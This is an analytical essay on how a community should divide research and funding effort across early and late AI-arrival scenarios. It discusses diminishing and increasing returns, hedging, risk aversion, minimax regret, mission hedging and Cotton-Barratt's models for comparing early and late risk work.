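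A rough estimate of the problem's difficulty is enough for this argument. Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there was an even chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. His formula gave a benefit of $22 for each extra dollar. If the even chance came only after a thousandfold increase, the benefit would be about $14. This tenfold change in difficulty lowers the benefit by only a third because the formula depends on the logarithm of difficulty. The benefit is directly proportional to the value of success, so a tenfold error in that estimate would change the result tenfold.

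Someone with no idea of the scale at all might use a Pareto distribution, which gives very large difficulties a substantial probability. Cotton-Barratt notes that the chance of success from the next unit is then α ÷ *z*, where α describes how quickly the large difficulties become less probable, so it again falls as one over the work done so far. The resemblance is weaker for a planner who commits a large budget in advance and has to allow for the chance that earlier units will already have solved the problem. The marginal return then falls with *k* = 1 + α. If doubling the work so far has an even chance of success, α is 1 and *k* is 2, so the best split of the 100 units would be 26/42/32 rather than 20/50/30.

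He also described cases where the approximation fails. Some tasks have a predictable part that always takes, say, 1,000 units of effort, so the first few hundred units cannot succeed. Others have a slow but certain solution that takes perhaps 100,000 units, and the only doubt is whether someone will find a quicker one. The chance of success then jumps when total effort reaches the amount the slow method needs.

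### Fields with many problems

A scenario usually presents many problems rather than one. Cotton-Barratt argued that actual returns, as well as expected returns, then tend to be logarithmic. For example, a field might have ten problems that take about 1 unit of work each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, all equally useful to solve. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten with 10 units of work, the next ten with another 100 and the last ten with another 1,000, so each group of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before.

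The result holds only if difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are no more useful on average than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Researchers don't need to know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modeled the case where they know nothing about difficulty and work on everything at once, using a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Logarithmic returns would halve the marginal return between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work. In the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.5. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic case. He suspected that the slower fall came from the model's fixed list of problems, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

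Choosing among ideas follows a similar pattern. An EA Forum essay, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, considers someone who generates many proposals and keeps the best. For many kinds of proposal, the expected quality of the best one grows no faster than the logarithm of the number generated, and more slowly still if quality follows a bell curve. Searching for a better idea can remain worthwhile for much longer in fields where a few proposals are enormously better than the others and people can recognise them in advance.

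### What the evidence shows about research

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached the same law from historical data in 1978. As Cotton-Barratt recounts, Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially, which implies that each doubling of resources brought the same number of discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. Neither case isolates the effect of resources, because much else changed over the same decades. Cotton-Barratt also concedes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain the pattern in drug approvals.

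He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in young ones, where returns therefore fell more slowly. Young fields are the better comparison for a community preparing for a new kind of danger, and using them would move the best split from 20/50/30 towards 11/66/24. However, the number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain measure of progress.

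*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) looked at individual researchers instead of fields. It compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec between 1998 and 2012 with how many papers they published and how often others cited them. Across health, the natural sciences and engineering, and the social sciences, researchers with twice the funding scored only 6% to 25% higher on these measures. That corresponds to a *k* between about 0.7 and 0.9, and to a best split between 15/58/27 and 19/51/30, close to the logarithmic answer.

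The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. When Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers, they found that returns fell much more slowly. In the natural sciences and engineering, twice the funding then went with almost twice as many papers, and the number of highly cited papers rose faster than funding, which would mean increasing returns. The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in each area. In the natural sciences and engineering, these 20 received about 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about five times as many papers, but many were deans and heads of department who may have had little time for research. The study also cannot show that more money led to more papers.

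Extra money doesn't give a researcher more time, but it lets a field hire more people. However, a field can run out of good problems, which won't happen to a single researcher in a large field. Returns to funding a field could therefore fall more slowly or more quickly than returns to funding one person, and the studies of individuals don't show which.

The question matters most if returns fall slowly. Mongeon and colleagues mention a study by Nag and others of 720 American bioscientists, in which a laboratory with a 10% larger budget produced 7.5% more articles. That would make *k* about 0.25. With that value, the best split across the three scenarios would be 2/87/11, with a score of 16.4. Putting all 100 units on the middle scenario would score 15.8, and the 20/50/30 split would score only 15.1. A community that assumed logarithmic returns would therefore do worse than one that planned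 only for its best guess.

Cotton-Barratt, whose 2015 model for comparing early and late risks assumes logarithmic returns, warned that this assumption was doing "quite a bit of work" and that a different rate could change the conclusions substantially. It is reasonable to start from logarithmic returns, repeat the calculation with *k* between about 0.5 and 2, and trust only the features of the split that hold throughout. In the three-scenario example, the middle scenario always gets the most effort when others have done no work, but this result is no longer reliable once others have supplied 60 units for that scenario.

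### When returns rise

The analysis so far assumes that each unit of work achieves less than the one before. If returns rise instead, the equal-marginal-return rule can lead to the worst possible split. The rule finds a point where small shifts of work make no difference to the total, and under increasing returns that point gives the lowest total. Suppose the benefit grows with the square of the work, so that twice the work achieves four times as much. Marginal returns are then equal across the three scenarios at a split of about 48/19/32, with the most work on the least likely scenario. That split scores 968, the lowest possible total for 100 units of work, while putting everything on the middle scenario scores 5,000.

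Small research groups may have returns of this kind, because colleagues improve one another's work. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled this effect and compared the model with official assessments of British research groups. They found that quality per person rose steadily with group size up to a breakpoint, which differed between disciplines, and rose much less beyond it. Below the breakpoint, a group's total output therefore rises faster than its size. They concluded that a discipline does best by supporting medium-sized groups over large ones, and that small groups should try to grow.

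A follow-up on statistics and operational research, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), distinguishes the breakpoint from the critical mass, a smaller size that a group needs to be viable in the long term. The evidence for a minimum size is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Academic research groups* (2015) reports that several citation analyses found no threshold below which groups do poor work, and that in one subject the critical mass was perhaps only one or two people. Good groups also attract more staff, so part of the link between size and quality may come from quality increasing size.

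Even where a critical mass exists, it applies to a single team, and a scenario can have several teams. If a good team needs five people, a community of 100 can have four teams on the early scenario, ten on the middle one and six on the late one, which keeps the 20/50/30 split exactly. The minimum team size becomes a serious constraint only if it is large compared with a scenario's share of people. A community of ten could form only two such teams, so it would have to leave out at least one scenario.

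The start-up work in a new scenario can have the same effect. Before a team produces anything useful, it may have to learn a subject, hire specialists and get to know the relevant officials. Suppose this takes a fixed number of units in each scenario, and later work has square-root returns. The table shows the best score available to a planner who enters only the middle scenario, the middle and late ones, or all three.

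| Cost of entering each scenario | Middle only | Middle and late | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 units | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 15 units | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 25 units | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

If entering a scenario takes 5 units of effort, the planner should still enter all three. At 15 units, the planner should drop the early scenario, and at 25, concentrate on the middle one alone. For a community with 1,000 units, these amounts are small, so it should enter all three scenarios in every row. Small communities should therefore concentrate their effort more often than large ones.

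Because the equal-marginal-return rule cannot choose between these options, the planner has to compare them directly. For each possible set of scenarios, the planner sets aside the effort needed to enter them and divides the rest by the rule. The planner then picks the set with the highest score. With three scenarios there are only seven sets to check. A planner who looked only at the value of the next unit of effort would never enter any scenario, since the first unit achieves nothing in any of them.

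### Campaigns that win or lose outright

Political campaigns are a common example of increasing returns, because a bill either passes or fails, and a campaign that stops two votes short may achieve nothing. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, argues that the effective altruism movement's research assumes too readily that returns diminish and that the easiest gains come first, and that this counts against attempts to change large institutions.

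How much the objection changes the best split depends on what the campaigners know about the threshold. Suppose there is one campaign for each of the three scenarios, with equal stakes. A campaign succeeds if it receives enough work to reach its threshold and otherwise achieves nothing. A split's score is the probability that the campaign for whichever scenario occurs has succeeded.

| What the planner believes about the work needed | All 100 units on middle | 20/50/30 |
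|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 units | 0.50 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 100 units, all equally likely | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Anything from 1 to 100 units, with 1–10 as likely as 10–100 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

In the top row, the split fails in all three scenarios because no campaign reaches 60. In the middle row, each extra unit adds the same chance of success, so returns are constant and all the effort should go to the most likely scenario. In the bottom row, there is a good chance that a campaign needs very little work, so dividing the effort gives the planner a chance to succeed in each scenario. This is Cotton-Barratt's case of unknown difficulty again, and the best split is proportional to the probabilities.

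The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) makes a related point about charities. A charity may be unable to use money beyond some limit, but if donors don't know where the limit is, the expected value of their donations declines smoothly. Uncertainty also smooths out a threshold at the start of a campaign, but as the middle row shows, smooth returns don't necessarily diminish. They diminish from early on only if a small effort has a real chance of being enough.

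Experienced campaigners often know more than that. Late in a campaign, they may know from counting votes that they need five more. That puts them close to the top row, and they should finish that campaign before starting another. Years earlier, when nobody knows whether a reform would meet serious opposition, the bottom row describes their situation better. The same community could reasonably begin with small efforts in several scenarios and concentrate later, once it has learned which campaigns it could win.

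### Research meant to change a decision

Research meant to inform a decision also faces a threshold. Suppose an official will prepare for an early danger only if its probability exceeds 30%, and the current estimate is 20%. A small study that could raise the estimate to 25% at most would not change the official's plans, so it would have no value for that decision. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value under quite general conditions. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that because free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, its marginal value must rise over some range if the first small amount adds nothing and the information is useful at all.

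Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that whether returns to information ever rise depends on how one measures information and who chooses it. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information available for a given amount, returns never rise. This is because half the information of a decisive study can take the form of a one-in-two chance of getting its full result, which is worth half as much as the study itself. If somebody chose the least useful information instead, the first small amount would almost always be worthless.

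Whitmeyer measures information rather than money, and a funder usually cannot pay half the price of a study for a 50% chance of getting it. But a funder can choose studies with at least one plausible result that would change what somebody does. Two groups that can each afford half of a decisive study would also do better to pay for it together than to commission two studies that leave the official's estimate below 30%.

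## Spreading effort, hedging and aversion to risk

The planners in the calculations so far wanted the highest expected benefit, so they divided their work only when returns diminished. People who favour a mix often have other motives. They may want to avoid the worst outcome, fear learning that they spent ten years on the wrong problem, or want somebody to be ready if the danger comes early. People call all of this hedging, and these motives are easy to confuse because they sometimes lead to the same split, though they can also lead to opposite ones.

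### Four reasons to spread effort

Suppose a danger has a 60% chance of coming late and a 40% chance of coming early, and a planner has 100 units of work to divide between the two scenarios. Returns are constant, so every unit aimed at the scenario that occurs brings one unit of benefit. A planner who cares only about expected benefit puts all 100 units on the late scenario, for an expected benefit of 60 units.

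When returns diminish, spreading work can raise the average benefit even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk. If benefit grows with the square root of the work, the best split is about 69 units on the late case and 31 on the early one. This split brings an average benefit of 7.2, compared with 6.0 for putting everything on the late case.

Suppose returns are constant again, but the planner is averse to risk and would rather have 50 units for certain than an even chance of 0 or 100. One way to model this is to maximise the average of the square root of the benefit. The best split is again 69/31, because the arithmetic is the same, but the curve now describes the planner's attitude to risk. Spreading effort this way lowers the expected benefit from 60 to about 54 but guarantees at least 31.

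This planner is averse to risk in what the work achieves, or in other words does not want to have worked in vain. Someone averse to bad outcomes considers how the whole world turns out, including what the work did not affect. Suppose that without the work, the world would be at 300 units if the danger came late and at 0 if it came early. A planner who maximises the average square root of the world's total puts all 100 units into the early scenario, where the world is worst off.

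A household buys fire insurance even though it will probably pay more than it gets back, because money is worth more to people who have just lost their home. Similarly, a unit of preparation may be worth twice as much in the early scenario if nobody else has prepared for it. Its expected value is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a unit aimed at the late scenario, so even a planner with no aversion to risk would put all their effort into the early scenario. This is the leverage described in earlier sections.

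| What the planner wants | Returns to work | Late/early split |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected benefit | Constant | 100/0 |
| Highest expected benefit | Square root | 69/31 |
| Not to have worked in vain | Constant | 69/31 |
| To avoid a bad world, which stands at 300 if late and 0 if early | Constant | 0/100 |
| Highest expected benefit, with early work worth double | Constant | 0/100 |

One way to identify a planner's motive for dividing effort is to ask what they would do if another group promised to cover the early scenario thoroughly. Most would shift effort back towards the late scenario. A planner who fears having worked in vain would keep dividing it, because the other group's success would not improve their own record.

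### Markowitz's theory of portfolios

The financial theory of diversification starts from aversion to risk. In 1952, the American economist Harry Markowitz pointed out that an investor who seeks only the highest expected return has no reason to diversify and should put everything into the most promising asset. Since sensible investors do diversify, he proposed that they care about both the mean return and its variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far returns typically fall from the mean.

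Suppose share A has a mean return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while share B has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 10. An investor who puts a fraction *w* into A gets a mean of 10*w* + 6(1 − *w*). The variance also depends on the correlation ρ, which runs from 1 if the shares always move together to −1 if they always move in opposite directions:

variance = 20²*w*² + 10²(1 − *w*)² + 2 × ρ × 20 × 10 × *w*(1 − *w*)

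| Portfolio | Mean | Standard deviation if ρ = 1 | if ρ = 0 | if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 6% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% A, 80% B | 6.8% | 12 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Half each | 8% | 15 | 11.2 | 5 |
| All A | 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The entry for 20% A with unrelated shares is surprising because adding a little of the riskier share gives a cautious investor a higher return and smaller swings than holding B alone. The risk of an asset therefore depends on what else the investor holds. Markowitz's theory identifies the portfolios with the least variance for each mean return, and the investor chooses among them according to how much risk he or she will bear.

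Work on two mutually exclusive scenarios looks ideal for this treatment, because the correlation between their payoffs is exactly −1. In the 60/40 example, putting all effort into the late scenario yields an average of 60 units with a standard deviation of 49, while an even split yields 50 units for certain. An investor might well prefer the even split.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

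An investor with shares in twenty companies can make money on all of them, but only one of a planner's scenarios will happen. If the planner divides 100 units of effort equally among four scenarios, 75 will be wasted unless some of the work carries over. Omissions are also riskier for the planner, who still has a 25% chance of achieving nothing after covering three of four equally likely scenarios. An investor who leaves out one of the twenty companies is almost as safe as before.

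Work on a scenario also has no market price. When many investors want a share, its price rises until it is no longer a bargain, so an ordinary investor can hold a little of everything, in proportion to its market value, and trust that others have done much of the judging. No similar mechanism makes work on a crowded scenario more expensive, so a funder who copied the community's present split would copy its mistakes. Investors who change their minds can also sell their shares the same afternoon, whereas a researcher can't exchange a half-finished doctorate on one scenario for work on another. And investors can estimate variances from decades of returns, but each scenario happens at most once.

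The most important difference is between an investor's wealth and the good of the world. Investors have good reason to be averse to risk because the second million dollars improves a person's life less than the first, but the hundredth life saved matters as much as the first. One community's work is also usually a small part of everything that makes the world go well or badly. If the world stood at 10,000 units in both scenarios, a planner who maximised the average square root of its total would put all 100 units on late, just as a planner who did not mind risk would, because the square-root curve is almost straight over so short a stretch.

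Even when the danger is extinction, aversion to risk doesn't affect how to divide effort if the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and survival. Suppose each unit of work lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point in the scenario it aims at. Putting all 100 units on the late scenario would lower the overall chance by 6 points, and putting them all on the early one would lower it by 4. Anyone who prefers survival should choose the late scenario, however much they dislike risk. Aversion to risk can change the split only if some catastrophes, or some kinds of survival, are worse than others.

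Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He uses a much weaker rule, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that this rule alone supports most of the plausible recommendations of expected-value reasoning if people are uncertain enough about how factors unrelated to their choice will affect how good the world is. A planner who is sceptical of expected value may therefore still have little room for caution.

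### Caring about one's own difference

The remaining motive is the wish not to have worked in vain, and many donors act on it. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine a donor with $1,000 to give to a malaria bednet charity, a charity that deworms children, or both. He thinks the bednets are slightly better on average, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting his money instead of giving it all to one charity cuts the chance that it does no good from 50% to perhaps 25%.

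The philosophers argue that this reasoning makes sense only if the donor is averse to risk in the difference he makes himself. They argue that purely benevolent people, meaning those who prefer whatever makes the world better, would not have this aversion. One of their examples uses a coin toss, which can stand here for an even chance of an early or a late danger. The table shows how good the world would be, with numbers close to theirs.

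| Plan | If the danger is late | If it is early |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Spread the work | 20 | 10 |
| All on early | 10 | 21 |

Spreading adds 10 units in either case, while putting everything on the early case adds either 21 units or nothing. A donor averse to risk in his own contribution may well prefer to spread. But spreading leaves the world with an even chance of a total of 10 or 20 units, and concentrating leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 21, so concentrating stochastically dominates spreading. A donor who maximised the average square root of his own contribution would still spread unless concentrating could add more than 40 units.

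Donors like this can also do worse as a group. In another of the paper's examples, two people each choose between saving two lives for certain, while causing a small harm, and a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. If both people gamble, they are certain to save four lives. If each is averse to the risk of saving nobody, both choose the certain option, and they save the same number of lives but also cause two small harms.

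Work on mutually exclusive scenarios has this structure. Suppose two teams have ten units of work each, and a team that covers both scenarios must spend one unit learning the second subject. If one team specialises in the early scenario and the other in the late one, ten units are useful whichever scenario occurs. If both teams hedge, each has 4.5 useful units, for a total of nine. Greaves and colleagues note that people avoid this loss if they are averse to risk in what they achieve *together*. They then ask why the group should be those two people, rather than everybody.

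Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves leads to a similar dispute. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. This preference might lead a campaigner who has no idea which party will win an election to befriend both, so that she has the same influence whoever wins. Greaves and colleagues reply that if she were averse to ambiguity about the country's future, she would tend to befriend only the party likely to govern worse, because the country would need her influence most if that party won.

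The research organisation Rethink Priorities has modelled the choices of donors with different attitudes to risk, and these choices depend heavily on which risk the donors want to avoid. Donors who fear making no difference tend to spread their gifts and to prefer global health to reducing the risk of extinction, while those who fear the worst outcomes for the world can give even more to prevent catastrophe than they would if they only maximised expected value.

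Defenders of difference-making can argue that people should attend to their own effects because they know far more about those than about the total value of the world. This is a reason to look at differences, but not to be averse to risk in them. A planner who maximises the *expected* difference doesn't need to know the total either, and avoids both of the problems above. Another difficulty is that a difference is measured against doing nothing, and it can be unclear what counts as doing nothing. For a researcher already employed on late scenarios, it could mean carrying on or resigning, and which choice looks safest may depend on which baseline is used.

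A better defence is that people want their lives to have meaning, and that failing for forty years is a real loss even if the gamble was a good one. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this motivates many donors, and they stop short of calling it wrong. Wanting a meaningful career is reasonable, but it is a poor basis for a community's portfolio, because the people in danger gain nothing from an even distribution of credit.

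### Minimising regret

The fear of having worked in vain is closely related to minimax regret, a rule in decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a plan in a given scenario is the gap between what it achieves there and what the best available plan would have achieved. A planner who follows the rule chooses the plan whose largest regret in any scenario is smallest, without using the probabilities of the scenarios.

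Ord's choice between a book and a quicker project, from the first section, shows how it works.

| Plan | AI within five years (20%) | AI later (80%) | Expected benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0 (regret 70) | 100 (regret 0) | 80 | 70 |
| Quicker project | 70 (regret 0) | 70 (regret 30) | 70 | 30 |

Minimax regret favours the quicker project, while expected value favours the book. If the author could divide the effort freely, minimax regret would recommend putting 30% into the book, which would limit the regret to 21 units in both scenarios. Minimax regret would give the same answers if the chance of AI within five years were one in a thousand. It is therefore a reasonable fallback for people who can't say anything about the probabilities, but a bad choice for anyone else.

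In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said he suspects that people avoid long projects because they ask themselves, "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" He imagined finishing a manuscript after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher was typesetting it, and said the regret would be huge. But he thinks people should compare expected values instead. A one-in-five chance of being too late matters little if the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative. That chance would have to exceed 90% before the quicker project had the higher expected value.

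Ord added that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding this way. Textbooks do discuss Savage's minimax regret rule, but the habit Ord describes is cruder because a person afraid of feeling like a chump considers only the embarrassment of finishing a book too late. Savage's rule also includes the regret of an author who plays safe by not writing the book and then finds there were twenty years in which people could have read it.

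### Is hedging against early AI consistent with this?

A few months earlier, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, Ord had strongly recommended that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against AI arriving early. He could seem to recommend caution in one work and condemn it in the other.

The two pieces of advice are mostly consistent, because Ord's reason for hedging is that the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon, not that the author might be embarrassed. Ord also defines hedging mildly, as giving early AI somewhat more effort than "the raw probabilities would warrant", and raw probabilities leave out leverage. Suppose early AI has a 20% chance and work achieves twice as much there. With logarithmic returns, expected value is highest when early AI gets 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or a third of the effort. A community that raised early AI's share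 from 20% to 33% would be hedging in Ord's sense even if its only aim were to maximise its expected impact.

If the community went on to 45%, it would be hedging in the stricter sense, giving up some expected benefit to limit the harm in the early scenario. Ord does not say whether he would accept that loss, but his remarks on regret suggest that he would want a reason based on how bad the outcome would be. At 90%, the community would be betting on early AI rather than hedging. Ord warns against this in both places, and he worries that some professionals in the field may already be doing it.

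In the interview, Ord does not ask each person to hedge. He thinks that someone with a rare chance to reach a senior government post by 2035 may do best to pursue it, and that someone doing useful work on early AI should carry on. Their choices look like opposite bets, but together they can make a balanced portfolio.

### Mission hedging

A foundation can hedge with money in a way that it cannot with work, by choosing investments that will be worth most in the scenario where it most needs to spend. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this mission hedging. For example, a charity that fights climate change might hold shares in oil companies. If the oil business does well, emissions will probably be higher than expected, and the charity will have more money to respond with.

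Suppose a foundation that worries about early AI has $100 million to invest. It gives early AI a 30% chance, and it thinks a dollar would do three times as much good in that scenario as in the late one.

| Investment | Value if AI is early | Value if AI is late | Expected value in money | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fund | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million | 240 |
| AI shares | $300 million | $80 million | $146 million | 326 |

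An ordinary investor would choose the broad fund, which has a higher mean and no variance. The foundation should choose the AI shares. They leave it with slightly less money on average, but they produce an expected 0.3 × 300 × 3 + 0.7 × 80 × 1 = 326 units of good, compared with 240 for the broad fund. This calculation assumes no aversion to risk. The foundation accepts more variable wealth because the AI shares are worth most when its money does the most good.

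The argument depends on a dollar doing more good in the early scenario than in the late one, which is far from certain. As described earlier, Forethought thinks large sums are hard to spend well at short notice. If a dollar did only half as much good in the early scenario as in the late one, the broad fund would do more good, with 127.5 units against 101. The foundation also has to be able to sell its shares before it needs the money, so a sharp rise in their price would not help if it came only after AI had transformed the world.

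Other donors' holdings also matter, because if many of them own AI shares, early AI would make them all rich at the same time, and additional donations would then achieve less. A donor whose fortune comes from an AI company is already hedged, and may do more good by selling some shares so that there is still money if AI arrives late. Some foundations will also refuse to own companies whose work they consider dangerous. Buying a few existing shares probably does little to help such a company grow, but a foundation that profits from the danger may find it harder to get others to take its warnings seriously.

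## A model for comparing work on early and late risks

The foundation in the last example assumed that a dollar would do three times as much good if AI came early. In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt tried to calculate such a multiple for his two scenarios. Both involved the problem of making human-level AI safe, which he labelled S if AI came soon (within 20 years) and L if it came later (in 20 to 70 years). Almost everyone thought L was much more likely, so he asked whether other factors could outweigh the difference in likelihood.

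### Why early risks depend on present people

Someone who was at school in 2015 could spend a whole career preparing for AI that arrived in 2060. If it had arrived in 2025, people already working in 2015 would have had to do almost all the preparation. Kumar's profile of the follow-up project summarizes the argument: work on long-term problems can happen later, when more people can do it, while work on near-term ones "has to happen now if it is to happen at all".

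The argument also depends on diminishing returns, because being irreplaceable doesn't in itself make anyone's work more valuable. With diminishing returns, an extra year of work is worth more on the problem that will receive less work. An early danger leaves less time for work to accumulate, and probably less time for other people to notice the problem.

The same reasoning applies to other dangers. The EA Forum's topic page describes the risk from asteroids as roughly even over time. Later generations can prepare for impacts in their own centuries, but only people alive now can prepare for one in the next decade.

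### The first model

Cotton-Barratt's first model measures the direct value of a little extra work. It assumes that this work has no effect on how much others do:

*v*(S) ÷ *v*(L) = [*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*n*(S) ÷ *n*(L)] × [*r*(L) ÷ *r*(S)]

A result above 1 favours the early problem. Here *p* is the probability that people will have to face the problem. For L, this accounts for the chance that no other catastrophe comes first. *n* measures how useful present work is compared with work done shortly before AI arrives. *r* is the total work the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution, with poorly aimed work discounted. The last ratio has L on top because an extra unit of work is worth less when others do more.

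That ratio comes from logarithmic returns, under which one more well-aimed unit of work adds *c* ÷ *r* to the chance of success, where *c* is a constant that depends on the range of possible difficulties. A unit of present work counts as only *n* well-aimed units, so it adds *c* × *n* ÷ *r*. Multiplying that by *p* gives the value of the work, and *c* cancels from the comparison if it is the same for both problems.

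Suppose the early AI problem has an 11% chance of arising and will receive 1,000 researcher-years of work, while the late one has a 50% chance and will receive 10,000. A year of work done now is worth 0.6 of a well-aimed year if spent on the early problem and 0.4 if spent on the late one. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, *c* is 1 ÷ 9.2. An extra researcher-year then lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 7 in a million if spent on the early problem and about 2 in a million if spent on the late one. Before rounding, the early work is worth 3.3 times as much, although the early problem is less than a quarter as probable.

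### Nearsightedness

The factor *n* represents nearsightedness, a term from Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger, focus on the wrong part of the right one, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research on distant risks was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

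If that is right for late AI, *n*(L) is below 0.1. The ratio *n*(S) ÷ *n*(L) could then be very large, but only if people see the early problem clearly. If a year of present work on early AI is worth 0.15 of a well-aimed year, the ratio could be close to 1.5, and most of the effort on both problems is wasted.

Kumar's profile gives the example of researchers who spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use a completely different design. The profile predicted designs far different from those of 2016, but the leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks. Research that looked like a risky bet on a passing technology was therefore at least aimed at the right general kind of system, which shows that nearsighted people can also misjudge which work will prove useless.

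### The second model

Cotton-Barratt thought the first model's most questionable assumption was that present work doesn't affect future work. His second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that each field grows exponentially, driven by the work and attention it has already received, until people need the solution. If past work on a problem amounts to 100 researcher-years, one more researcher-year makes the total 1% larger, and it stays 1% larger than it would otherwise have been.

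Under logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same benefit whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 10,000. The arrival date and the final total therefore drop out, leaving:

*v*(S) ÷ *v*(L) = [*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*h*(L) ÷ *h*(S)]

Here *h* is the work done on each problem so far. A newcomer makes a larger proportional difference to a field where less work has been done. Nearsightedness also drops out, because most of the benefit comes from people who join later, when the problem is closer and easier to see.

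Cotton-Barratt thought that the assumption of unbroken exponential growth was probably unrealistic and that it favoured late work. Real fields level off once they have recruited the people who are easiest to interest, and an early boost then matters less. He also assumed that work on one problem would not attract people to the other. This is doubtful, since a researcher who joins the field because of early AI can stay in it if AI turns out to be late.

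### What the researchers estimated

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it. He collected five estimates of each of the other three ratios, without discussion. The last two columns of the table show how each model's result changes if one ratio moves from its lowest to its highest estimate while the others stay at their medians.

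| Ratio | Estimates | Median | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S) ÷ *p*(L), probability | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 2.6 to 26 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| *n*(S) ÷ *n*(L), usefulness of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.6 | – |
| *r*(L) ÷ *r*(S), total work | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.5 to 9.9 | – |
| *h*(L) ÷ *h*(S), work so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 | – | 0.2 to 2.2 |
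| All together | | | 0.12 to 153 | 0.17 to 17 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the late problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on the early one.

The bottom row combines the lowest estimates of every ratio, then the highest. The first model's result moves from about 0.12, a clear case for late work, to about 150, an overwhelming case for early work. Nothing in the report suggests that any one person held all the extreme opinions. But each came from someone who worked on these questions professionally, and Cotton-Barratt observed that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

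The ratio of total work deserves the most suspicion, because its lowest estimate is the only one that reverses the first model's answer by itself. The ratio also depends heavily on how fast annual work grows. If AI arrives after 10 years in the early case and 45 in the late one, 4% annual growth gives the late problem about ten times as much work in total, which matches the median. At 10% growth, it gets about 45 times as much. The EA Forum version of Forethought's note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, puts the effective altruism movement's past growth at 10% to 25% a year, though hardly any field could sustain that for 45 years.

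The cause of the growth matters as much as its speed. If more people will join regardless of what anyone does now, the late problem will be crowded, and the first model applies, which favours early work. If people will join only because others started the field, the growth is a benefit of present work, and the second model applies.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between his models, though not necessarily halfway between 3.3 and 0.66. In the worked example, suppose past work amounts to 100 researcher-years on the early problem and 300 on the late one, which fits the median of 3. Under the second model's full feedback, one more year of work eventually adds 10 years to the early total and about 33 to the late one, far more than the 0.6 and 0.4 of a year that the work contributes directly. Even if the feedback is only a tenth as strong, the combined ratio falls to about 0.94,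 slightly in favour of late work.

### Averages, difficulty and stakes

When the values of early and late work in the models are uncertain, Cotton-Barratt asked for the ratio of their expected values and warned against averaging the ratio itself. Suppose there is an even chance that early work is worth 10 units and late work 1, or the other way round. The ratio of early to late is either 10 or 0.1, which averages about 5. But the ratio of late to early also averages about 5, so averaging the ratio makes each kind of work look about five times as valuable as the other. Each has an expected value of 5.5 units, so the correct ratio is 1.

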